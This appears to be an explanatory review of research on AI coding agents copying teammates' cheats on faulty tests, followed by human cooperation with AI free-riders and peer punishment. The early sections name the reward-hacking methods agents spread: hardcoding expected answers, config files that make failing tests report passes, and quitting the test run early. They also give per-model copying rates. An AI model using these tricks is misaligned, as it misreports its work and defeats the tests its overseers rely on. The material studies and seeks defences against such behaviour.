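| A cheat labelled "accepted", without the sentence | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| A cheat and the sentence, without a label | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| A cheat labelled "accepted", with the sentence | 81 of 84 (96%) |

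Many agents broke the rules after seeing only the code or only the sentence. The code alone had a larger effect than the sentence alone, and almost no agents stayed honest when they saw both.

Withdrawing approval for a cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the approval and penalised the cheater, but the agents could still read the method. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, close to the rate for a cheat that had never been approved.

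An agent that sees a teammate's cheating code learns both how to cheat and that a teammate has cheated. The code seems to matter more than knowing that a teammate cheated. When Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents still copied it, compared with all 84 when it was presented as a teammate's work.

Some examples of cheating had much less effect. When lone agents were shown a working cheat as an anonymous snippet, cheating rose only from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and crediting the snippet to an accepted teammate made no difference. Agents copied cheats written by other agents far more often than cheats written by the experimenters (48 of 84 versus 11 of 84), perhaps because the agents' cheats looked more like ordinary solutions.

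Some of the agents that copied may also have taken the accepted code as a sign that the odd answer was correct. If so, they were misled about the task and weren't knowingly breaking a rule. When a note in the record admitted that the test was faulty, copying roughly halved among GPT-4.1 agents (86% to 44%) and GPT-5.6 Terra agents (61% to 32%), but fell only from 95% to 81% among GPT-5.6 Luna agents.

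Vaid favours the permission explanation but takes the method explanation seriously. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, though such reasoning can leave out the real cause. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Vaid also measured the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was permitted). The model scored 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after the same cheat without labels, but the margins of error overlap.

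*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) also tests the effect of permission, using a rule that anyone knows how to break. Twelve models recommended office suppliers under a regulation that favoured certified ones, which cost nearly twice as much. News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance in only two of the twelve. A manager's blanket permission to choose any supplier lowered compliance much more, to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and penalty.

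The grading system wrote the word "accepted" in Vaid's record, so it resembles the manager's approval more than the peer getting away with an offence. Permission from whoever judges the work encourages cheating much more than seeing another agent go unpunished. But most agents in Vaid's teams copied a cheat that carried no approval, so permission from the grader can't explain why they copied it.

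### A confession in the team chat

A second large experiment found a much smaller average effect. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, ran 420 teams, each with three agents of the same model and a fourth that followed a script. Every agent had its own impossible task. One task was to write a function that identifies leap years and passes a test in which 1900 is wrongly listed as a leap year.

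After all three agents had run their tests once, the scripted agent either admitted in the team chat to writing the expected answer into its code and claimed that everyone does this, said that it had left the test failing and explained why in its report, or stayed silent. The table gives the share of agents that cheated.

| Model | Silent peer | Peer admits cheating | Honest peer |
|---|---|---|---|
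| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 98% | 45% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 90% | 73% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 77% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All models | 62.9% | 66.2% | 55.7% |

Two of the models could not have gotten worse. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the chat, and in 86% of cases its code passed the faulty test on the first run, before the scripted agent had posted anything. The two Claude models could have gotten much worse but did not change, although more than 90% of their agents read the confession.

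The remaining three models' average cheating rate rose from 80% to 88% after a confession and fell to 64% after an honest message. DeepSeek accounts for most of these changes, and it was about as easy to sway as GPT-5.6 Luna had been. The confession cut the share of honest DeepSeek agents from 22% to 2%, while one accepted cheat in Vaid's planted records cut the share of honest Luna agents from 56% to 4%. Kimi K3 didn't follow the confession at all, but two thirds of its agents had passed the faulty test before they could read the confession.

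The agents' instructions explain why cheating was so common to begin with. Ozer and colleagues forbade agents to change the test file but didn't expressly forbid writing the expected answer into the code. They also told every agent that its task would be accepted when all tests passed, and that its three earlier attempts had failed and been criticized. In Vaid's experiments, a sentence about acceptance was enough to raise cheating to 44%, even when the instructions explicitly banned it.

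The confession also gave other agents much less to copy. Vaid's agents could read complete, working code for the problem they were solving. Ozer and colleagues deliberately gave each agent a different task, so the confession in the chat was only one line about another agent's task. It mentioned a trick that most of the agents outside the Claude family used anyway.

The message taught almost nothing, so its effect on DeepSeek is good evidence that permission can matter without a new method. The excuse also spread. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% called cheating normal or standard practice after a peer confessed, compared with 3.4% when the peer stayed silent. They described cheating as a rule of their own group and seldom repeated that everyone does it. One Kimi agent, for example, wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites".

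### Which models copy?

Claude models seem immune to copying rule-breaking in both experiments, but an older Claude model copied it readily in another. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, until it regularly cheated on coding tests. It usually added a configuration file that made the testing software report failures as passes. They then gave other models between 3 and 10 of the trained model's passing submissions, presented as examples from the team's library, and asked them to solve new tasks.

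| Model that read the examples | Cheated after 3 examples | Cheated after 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 17% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | under 1% | under 1% |

Hu and colleagues' ranking has a Claude model near the top and an OpenAI model at the bottom, the reverse of Vaid's. This may be partly because the experiments tested different versions, since Claude Opus 5 copied far less than Opus 4.7 did. The instructions also differed. Vaid's banned the cheat, while Hu and colleagues' didn't mention cheating. A model that obeys explicit rules but otherwise follows its team's habits could be honest in Vaid's experiment and cheat in the other.

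Models could also solve this task honestly. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a cheat only if it passed the weak test and failed a stricter one, so a model that solved the task didn't count as cheating even if it copied the file. GPT-5.5 may have appeared honest partly because it needed to cheat less often. When its first attempt failed and it received the error messages, it went on to cheat 15% to 25% of the time.

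Low copying can also mean that a model didn't recognise the trick or couldn't carry it out. Llama 3.3 70B never cheated after reading the examples in the table. When the cheating model instead wrote it a plan in plain language, Llama cheated on 16% of problems with one attempt, and on 41% when both models could revise their work after a failure. The increase supports the idea that Llama hadn't worked out how to cheat from the examples, although a plan from a teammate is also close to an instruction.

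The form of a method also affects how often other models copy it. A second small model ended the test program before it could record a failure, and other models mostly copied this less. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because a configuration file looks like a reusable part of the testing setup, while a bare command to quit has no obvious connection with the task.

### How far does a cheat travel?

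GPT-5.6 Luna agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem were more likely to cheat on the next. Even though the second problem's record was empty, 70% of them cheated on it, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. They couldn't reuse the code from the first cheat, so they had kept the idea. When a fresh agent took on the second problem with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%, slightly above the 32% baseline.

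Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. The record didn't label anything as accepted. On one problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. Among people, by contrast, a free-rider's influence fades quickly beyond direct partners.

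On the other problem, the planted cheat didn't spread, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule. How far a cheat spreads therefore depends heavily on the task, and two problems are too few to show what is typical. Honest agents' failures may also have encouraged cheating on the first problem. In a related test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing that six honest teammates had failed, while none cheated when the record was empty.

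Hu and colleagues worked out when a rare cheat grows as work passes from one agent to the next. Suppose an agent reads *k* passing solutions by the previous agent, and a small share *x* of them are cheats. The chance that it sees one is about *k* × *x*. Let *θ* be the probability that an agent that sees one cheat goes on to cheat successfully, and *u* the probability that an agent without such an example solves its task honestly. Then:

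> next share of cheats ≈ *x* × *kθ* / *u*

With five examples and a 10% chance of copying a cheat, the share of cheats among accepted solutions grows by a quarter at each step if agents solve 40% of tasks honestly. If they solve 80% honestly, the share shrinks by more than a third at each step, because more of the accepted solutions are honest. In Vaid's problems, honest code can never pass, so every accepted solution is a cheat.

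Hu and colleagues' results from chains of agents mostly fit this account. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally reduced the share of cheating ones. But on hard tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro agents passed the quitting trick along increasingly often after the original cheater had left.

The trick also became easier to use as it passed from agent to agent. Later agents placed it inside otherwise normal code and added comments to justify it, and these comments became more common and more persuasive. After six steps, the resulting examples led Qwen3-235B to cheat in 51% to 87% of its submissions, compared with 9% to 16% for the original examples.

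This kind of spread needs only one source, but shifting a group's opinions can take many more. In one example from *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), 35 agents with fixed opinions permanently shifted the stated view of 50 others.

### Warnings and reviewers

An honest agent can stop much of the copying if it warns the others early enough. When Vaid had an honest agent name the faulty test and the rule in a chat message, cheating fell from 54 to 18 of 84 agents in the case where the cheat carried no label. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. In the large networks, cheating after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

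The same kind of warning was much less effective after the system had accepted the cheat. Despite the warning, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat was unlabelled. The warning's position also mattered. Putting a note above an honest agent's code in the record made almost no difference, as 78 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the note.

Warnings may help against other kinds of spread. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes ideas and goals that agents pass on by persuading one another in ordinary messages. These ideas and goals did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas.

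The honest peer in the experiment by Ozer and colleagues reduced DeepSeek's cheating from 78% to 45% just by saying what it had done, without criticising anyone. One likely reason is that it showed the other agents an alternative to cheating, since they had no instructions for handling an impossible task. On *ImpossibleBench*-style problems, an agent has nothing useful to submit unless reporting the fault counts as an answer. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) likewise found significantly less cheating when coding agents had a channel for reporting defects and a policy against cheating.

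The two Claude models told the user, unprompted, about the scripted agent's cheating in 87% to 97% of their final reports, while no other model did so in more than 20%. Almost none of the agents confronted the cheater in the chat, so a teammate still deciding what to do would not have seen their disapproval.

A reviewer can keep cheating out of the finished product without stopping its spread among agents. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission, and the reviewer approved only 1 of the 172 that cheated. The rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that read it cheated.

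In tests by Hu and colleagues, separate AI reviewers blocked most cheats, but most reviewers let more through when they could see that the code had passed the original tests. Even the reviewers that caught nearly every cheat rejected some genuine solutions.

Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Agents would then no longer see cheats marked as accepted and conclude that cheating is allowed, but they could still learn from a rejected cheat if the record showed it. Vaid didn't test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

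## Do people stop cooperating when the free-rider is an AI?

People probably give a little less when one member of their group is a free-riding AI, but there is no good evidence that they react more strongly to it than to a human free-rider. In the most direct experiment, neither the free-riding nor the AI label had a significant effect, though the design could have hidden a moderate effect of the free-riding.

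### Three people and a bot

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*, put three people and one bot in each group for ten rounds of the public goods game. Everyone had 100 tokens a round, and the marginal per-capita return was 0.375. The bot always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. Some groups knew the fourth player was an AI, while others believed it was a person. The final sample had 236 participants.

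In a study by Mutzner and colleagues, contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to 30 to 40 in every condition. The researchers had instead predicted that people would give less when playing with an AI and that a free-riding bot would erode cooperation.

| Comparison | Estimated difference in contributions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human label instead of AI label | +1.1 tokens | −5.3 to +7.5 |
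| Free-riding bot instead of always-giving bot | +1.1 tokens | −4.5 to +6.7 |
| Matching bot instead of always-giving bot | −2.8 tokens | −8.2 to +2.6 |

A second estimate, averaged over the whole sample, put contributions under the AI label between 3.9 tokens lower and 2.9 tokens higher than under the other label, with 90% confidence. The August 2026 revision concludes that contributions under the two labels were equivalent to within 5 tokens. Forty-four participants doubted what the researchers had told them about their group, but leaving them out didn't make the label's effect significant.

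### Where a free-rider's effect could hide

Participants saw only the group's total and their own earnings. If three people gave 41 tokens each and the AI gave nothing, the total was 123, about the same as if all four had given 31. Nobody could tell that the AI was the one holding back. The revised paper notes this and limits its conclusion to groups with anonymous, combined feedback.

A bigger problem for the free-riding result is that the regression held the others' previous contributions constant. A hidden free-rider can discourage people only by lowering the total they see, and the table's estimate for the free-rider excludes that effect. It shows only whether people behaved differently beside a free-rider when the others' contributions were the same. The excluded effect appears in another line of the results, where people gave 0.14 tokens more for each extra token in the measure of others'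 previous contributions, and this was statistically significant.

How much a free-rider matters then depends on how Mutzner and colleagues measured "others' contributions", which they don't define. Their estimates are consistent with an average per player that includes the bot. If the measure were the sum of the other three contributions, the model would predict contributions of 60 to 90 tokens, far more than people gave. If the measure left out the bot, the model would predict the highest contributions in groups with a free-rider, but groups with an always-giving bot gave the most.

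If the measure is the other three players' average contribution, a bot that gives 0 instead of 100 lowers it by 33 tokens, and each person gives about 5 tokens less in the next round. People also gave 0.28 tokens more for each token they had given the round before, so the loss builds up to about 7 tokens. It is fairer to compare the bot with an ordinary member, who gave about 41 tokens. A free-riding bot in that person's place would lower each person's contribution by about 2 tokens at first and 3 in the long run.

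An effect of 3 tokens per person would be hard to detect in a sample this size. Together, the three people would give only about 9 tokens less, compared with the 41 tokens that the bot itself withholds. In the long run, these participants changed their giving by about 0.19 tokens for each token of change in the others' average, less than half the response of the average student in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment.

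The 236 people also made up only about 80 groups, or roughly 13 for each combination of label and bot. Members of a group see the same totals and influence one another, so their choices aren't independent. But the paper treats them as independent, with about 40 observations per combination, and its model has no term for differences between groups. The true margins of error are therefore probably wider than reported.

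The 5-token limit on the label's effect needs a similar correction because it also comes from a model that holds the previous round constant. An effect that recurs every round would grow to about 1.6 times its initial size, so a lasting difference of 6 tokens is still possible, although the actual averages under the two labels were only a few tokens apart. The finding that the label made little difference in these groups is fairly sound, but the finding on the free-rider is much weaker, especially because there was no all-human group for comparison.

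### Machines as partners in pairs

Mutzner and colleagues expected a larger effect because people often cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine, which researchers call the machine penalty. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested whether this happens because people expect machines to be selfish or because they feel freer to take advantage of them.

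Participants played one of four games once, with either an anonymous person or an AI. In the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or leave the decision to the second, who could give both players 70 or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players chose at the same time, and defecting earned a player more points whatever the other did. In Chicken, defecting earned more only against a partner who cooperated. In the stag hunt, a player whose partner cooperated earned 100 points by cooperating and 50 by defecting.

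| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected the human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human, yet cooperated significantly less with it wherever they could gain at a cooperative partner's expense. The gap was largest for second players in the trust game, who already knew that their partner had cooperated. Participants also felt guilty about exploiting people but not about exploiting AI. Together, these findings are strong evidence that people cooperated less because they were willing to exploit the AI rather than because they distrusted it.

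People don't always cooperate less with AI than with humans. In the experiment in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024), people cooperated 52% of the time with humans and 49% with AI, a difference that wasn't significant. People who defected against an AI were still more likely than those who defected against a human to be exploiting a partner they expected to cooperate. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues) found that people cooperated less with AI than with humans in the United States but not in Japan. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes the gap as clearest in one-shot games without communication.

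The penalty doesn't tell us how people will respond to an AI free-rider, because a machine that gives nothing offers little to exploit. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) tested this response directly with 4,171 people. Each played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a program, described as either a bot or a person, and could see the program's choices. Some of the programs always defected.

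People cooperated less with bots overall. When a partner always defected, people cooperated less over time, but their cooperation fell more slowly if they thought the partner was a bot. In the first of the two experiments, the gap had closed by round 3, and by round 7 people were cooperating more with a defector they thought was a bot than with one they thought was a person. Harrell and Traeger suggest that people may have been trying to coax the bot into cooperating, or may tolerate behaviour from a bot that they wouldn't accept from a person.

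Participants then played another ten rounds with a new partner, who really was human. Those who had faced a constant defector gradually became less cooperative than those whose first partner had chosen at random. The effect was no smaller when the defector had been a bot, so an AI's defection can harm people who never dealt with it.

Having a bot as a first partner, even a cooperative one, also made people cooperate less with the new person. In the first experiment, this may have been because they suspected that their next partner was a bot too. In the second experiment, where people were paired differently, there was no general difference in suspicion, but the odds of cooperating were still 26% lower after a bot partner.

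### Giving less because AI might be involved

Labels seem to matter more when people have no past behaviour to go on. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) used the same four-player, 20-token game as Fischbacher and Gächter, but for a single round. All the players were human. People who couldn't use AI themselves gave an average of 9.5 tokens when nobody in the group could use it, and 7.4 when some of the others might be taking its advice.

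That 22% drop is only just significant on a one-sided test for a decrease. Participants' estimates of what others would give hardly changed (7.8 versus 7.3 tokens). Their estimates of what others would consider appropriate changed more, falling from 8.6 to 6.6. They may have given less because they felt less obliged to, rather than because they were more afraid of free-riders.

Some suspicion of AI would have been reasonable. When Atella-Suri and Kube asked for advice on the game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing in 95 of 100 attempts. Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing in 43 and giving everything in 54.

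Conditional cooperators also adjusted their contributions less in response to others' when AI might be involved. They would therefore contribute less at the start, but reduce their contributions less for each token that a free-rider kept.

### When people can see who gives

If people can choose who receives their help, they may simply stop helping the machine.

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, arranged two people and two bots in a ring. Each member could give up to 10 tokens to a neighbour, after learning how much that neighbour had just given to someone else. Each bot gave as much as its neighbour had given, so the bots weren't free-riders. Participants who knew about the bots still gave about half a token less per round than those who thought everyone was human. The reduction came mainly from people whose neighbour was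 a bot. People with a human neighbour gave about the same amount whether or not they knew about the bots.

A true free-rider can even lead people to share more with each other. In Shirado, Hou and Jung (2023), *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, five players were arranged in a line, and each had 30 units a round to divide between their neighbours. One bot shared nothing. When it was in the middle, this could have reduced each of the others' earnings by up to 75 units over ten rounds, but the average fall was only 17, which wasn't statistically significant. They gave more to each other and were more satisfied than people in all-human lines. When the bot was next to the end of the line, satisfaction fell.

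Most participants didn't know the player was a bot, but telling them made no significant difference. Cooperating was also easier than in a public goods game, because players couldn't keep their units and lost nothing by giving them away. The game shows that people can direct their giving away from a free-rider if they have someone else to give to.

### Effort beside an AI teammate

People can also cover for a teammate that does too little. In *Perceived Teammate Identity and Cooperative Behavior in Hybrid Human–Artificial Agent Teams*, Getu, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues (2026) gave each team member a section of a task and let participants work in their teammates' sections too. The teammates were all programs that behaved the same way, but some had human-like features and others carried an "artificial" label. In this task, people put about one third less effort into making up for the human-like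 teammates than for those labeled "artificial".

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* provides similar evidence for threshold games. In its experiment, people in successful mixed groups of people and artificial agents contributed more and earlier. However, groups are more likely to succeed when people give more, so this doesn't establish that the agents caused the extra giving.

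A good AI teammate may reduce human effort more than a poor one does. In *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025), teams played a video game, and some had a human member replaced by an automated player. Those teams did worse even though the AI was better at the game than people, and the remaining people trusted their team less and made less effort. *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices* (2023) reports that people generally made worse choices with an AI helper than alone, mainly because those who saw their results as losses sharply cut their effort once the helper joined.

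Some of these people were probably free-riding by leaving the work to the AI, and none were withdrawing from a free-rider. Similarly, Shirado and colleagues found that people wasted 29% of their units when a bot that shared everything was in the middle of the line, compared with 24% in all-human lines. A fall in human effort after an AI joins a team is therefore poor evidence that the AI is shirking.

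### Where one AI free-rider would matter most

The response that Mutzner and colleagues measured gives a rough idea of how much a group's make-up matters. The table assumes that each free-riding bot replaces a person who would have given 41 tokens, and that people respond equally strongly to the others' average contribution in every group.

| Group | Each person eventually gives less by |
|---|---|
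| 9 people, 1 free-riding bot | 1.1 tokens |
| 3 people, 1 free-riding bot | 3.1 tokens |
| 2 people, 1 free-riding bot | 4.4 tokens |
| 2 people, 2 free-riding bots | 5.7 tokens |
| 1 person, 1 or 3 free-riding bots | 8.0 tokens |

With a single bot, the people together contribute 8 to 10 fewer tokens at every group size. Small groups suffer more because that loss is a larger share of their total.

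The machine penalty, which the table leaves out, may also return when a group includes few other people. Mutzner and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Makovi and colleagues (2025), in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines. Only rewards and punishments together closed that gap. Georganta (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member*, reports lower trust in teams of one person and one AI than in all-human pairs, but no such difference in teams of three.

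People might cut their contributions several times more in response to a free-rider if they could see what each group member gave. Fowler and Christakis's players could see this, and they cut their next contribution by 0.19 tokens for each token that one groupmate withheld, compared with about 0.05 in Mutzner and colleagues' groups. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, and people who can identify an AI free-rider might make allowances for it, as they seem to have done when paired with the defecting bots.

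Cooperation also depends on whether people can choose whom to help. If they can, they can cut off the AI and keep helping one another. Cooperation is most at risk in a small group where everyone can see that the AI gives nothing, but can stop supporting it only by withdrawing support from everyone. None of these experiments tested this situation with a free-rider that people knew was an AI.

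## Does peer punishment stop free-riding, and does it work with AI agents?

In peer punishment, group members give up some of their own earnings to reduce another member's. This lets contributors respond to a free-rider without withholding their own contributions, which would also hurt the other contributors. Among people, it often stops free-riding if members can see who is holding back and those they punish can't easily retaliate. In comparable experiments, AI agents have mostly rewarded one another instead, or have contributed about the same amount with or without punishment.

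### How large does a fine have to be?

In the four-player game with a return of 0.4, a player gains 12 tokens by keeping all 20. Suppose each token that someone spends on punishment removes three tokens from the target. To make free-riding unprofitable, the other three players must together spend more than 4 tokens:

> 3 × tokens spent on punishment > 20 × (1 − 0.4) = 12

The others therefore need to spend at least 5 whole tokens. If the fine depends on how much the target withheld, they need to spend more than one token for every five withheld.

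Punishing a free-rider can bring a player more than it costs. If a free-rider loses 15 tokens and contributes 20 in the next round, each of the others receives 8 tokens from that contribution. A player who alone paid the 5 tokens for the punishment would be ahead after one round. But the other two receive their 8 tokens without paying anything, so each player would rather leave the punishing to someone else. Selfish players would never punish in the last round, because punishment can't bring any return by then. By the same backward reasoning that rules out contributions in a game of known length, they would not punish earlier either.

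Punishment also costs the group four tokens for each one spent, so a 5-token punishment costs 20 tokens, over 40% of the 48 that full cooperation adds in a round. Punishment therefore makes a group richer only if members rarely have to use it, or if it keeps contributions high for many rounds.

### People punish, and free-riders respond

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play the four-player game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, students saw what each groupmate had given and could then assign punishment points to any of them. Each point cut the target's earnings from that round by 10%. The first two points cost the punisher one token each, and further points cost more.

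A free-rider among three full contributors earns 44 tokens, so three punishment points would remove about 13 of them, just enough to cancel the gain from free-riding. The students punished more harshly. In groups that stayed together, someone who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points, enough to cut 44 tokens to about 14. People who gave slightly too little received much milder punishment.

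| Groups | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment | Final round without punishment | Final round with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same four people throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Contributions jumped as soon as students gained the option to punish and dropped as soon as they lost it, so the threat alone raised contributions. In the groups that stayed together, 82.5% of the students gave all their tokens in the final round with punishment. In the final round without it, 53% of the same students gave nothing.

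In the rounds without punishment, students saw only the group's total. To check whether people gave more simply because others could see what they gave, Fehr and Gächter ran two further sessions that showed individual contributions but allowed no punishment. Contributions were no higher than when students saw only the total.

Students punished even when they could expect nothing in return, as in the reshuffled groups. In Fehr and Gächter's later experiment, which Fowler and Christakis reanalysed, no two players met twice, and cooperation again flourished with punishment and broke down without it. Fehr and Gächter think anger at free-riders motivates the punishers and makes the threat of punishment credible.

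Punishment can also stop one person's defection from spreading. Fehr and Gächter cite a theoretical model in which even a minority of fair-minded punishers can get everyone to contribute. Selfish members contribute to avoid fines, and conditional cooperators then have a reason to keep contributing.

People also move to groups that punish. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let participants choose in every round between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group whose members could do neither. Many initially preferred the group without punishment or rewards, but about 93% ended up in the other. Scientific American's *Threat of Punishment Is Key to Cooperation* reports that contributions in the punishing group approached 100% by the 20th round, and that contributions in the other group fell to zero a few rounds later. Former free-riders began to punish others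 as soon as they joined the punishing group. Early punishments eventually made further punishment unnecessary, while rewards seemed to have little effect.

If punishment is mostly needed early on, its benefits should grow with the length of the game. *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Renner and Sefton, 2008) compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. In short games, the cost of punishing can cancel the gains from cooperation, but over 50 rounds punishment clearly left people better off. The final-round averages in Fehr and Gächter's stable groups suggest how large the gains can be. Raising everyone's contribution from 3.2 to 18.2 tokens is worth 9 tokens per person, or 36 per group, in every later round. That would cover almost two punishments a round if each cost the punisher 5 tokens and the target 15.

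### When contributors are punished too

Punishment encourages giving only if free-riders receive more of it than contributors do. To make free-riding unprofitable in the four-player game, the others must spend over 4 tokens more on punishing someone who gives nothing than on punishing someone who gives 20. If they spend 5 tokens on punishing each free-rider but also 2 on each full contributor, the difference is only 3, and free-riding is profitable again.

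Antisocial punishment is punishment of people who contribute at least as much as the punisher. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same public goods game in 16 cities and found that people in some cities punished almost only low contributors, while people in others punished high contributors just as much. In some places, antisocial punishment cancelled the benefit of allowing punishment. It was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law.

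Revenge is one likely motive for punishing high contributors, because a free-rider who has just lost tokens may suspect them of having punished him. Fehr and Gächter made revenge difficult by telling students only the total punishment they had received and listing their groupmates in a new order every round. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let people fine whoever had fined them, and they did so after about a quarter of punishments. Contributors became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment.

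Few groups outside the laboratory can offer punishers this kind of protection, which is one reason to have a central authority do the punishing. Another option is to reward contributors, since people have no reason to retaliate for a reward. Dartmouth's *For Cooperation That Lasts, Reward Beats Punishment* (2026) describes a theoretical model in which rewarding consistent cooperation increased the number of reliable volunteers. Punishing free-riders never produced the same stable result, however the researchers adjusted the punishment. The model has not yet been tested on people, and Gürerk and colleagues' participants responded more to punishment than to reward.

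### Language models prefer rewards

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted Gürerk's experiment for language models. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend up to 20 extra tokens rewarding or punishing the others. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the agent being punished.

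| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Gürerk's experiment | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | nearly 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
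| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

The researchers ran these tests between January and March 2025, so all the models are now old. Llama-3.3-70B contributed as much as people did, but it mostly rewarded others, while people mostly punished. GPT-4o rarely punished and earned the most, although it contributed less than Llama. Rewards in this game only move tokens from one agent to another, while each token spent on punishment destroys four.

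Rewards may have given the Llama agents enough reason to contribute. With all seven agents in one group, each contributed token returned about 0.23 tokens to its contributor, so an agent gained about 15.4 tokens by keeping 20 instead of contributing them. Without punishment, the agents would have earned an average of 40 tokens plus 0.6 for every token contributed, or 51.2. The Llama agents earned 4.4 tokens less, which implies that each spent about 1.1 tokens a round on punishment. If the ratio in the table counts tokens, each also spent roughly 18 on rewards. An agent that lost 18 tokens in rewards by free-riding would have lost more than it gained.

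Nobody tested that threat, because no Llama agent free-rode. The experiment also doesn't show that the agents needed rewards to contribute. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always contributed in Li and Shirado's one-round game, which had no sanctions. To test whether sanctions contain a defector, researchers would have to add one to such a group and compare results with and without sanctions.

The o1-mini agents free-rode in 69% of their decisions, and sanctions didn't stop them. They increasingly chose the group without sanctions, and their contributions eventually fell to zero. One agent explained that contributing nothing was the best strategy there because no mechanism enforced cooperation. Most people in Gürerk's experiment moved to the group with sanctions instead. A group that relies on punishment therefore needs some way to apply it to members who would rather avoid it.

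Punishment can also fail when agents opt into it. The o3-mini agents at medium reasoning always chose the group with sanctions and punished fairly often, but they kept contributing about 10 tokens. At high reasoning, o3-mini agents earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. That result comes from a single run, but it shows that a group can lose more tokens to punishment than it gains from cooperation.

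### Punishment that changes nothing

Teo added a punishment stage to the ordinary four-player game for the Qwen 2.5 models. As in the calculation above, an agent could spend one token to remove three from another agent. The last column of the table shows how much the punishment an agent received changed with each extra token it contributed. Negative numbers mean that low contributors received more punishment.

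| Model size (parameters) | Final-round contribution without punishment | Final-round contribution with punishment | Change in punishment received per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | +0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | +0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | +0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | +0.41 |
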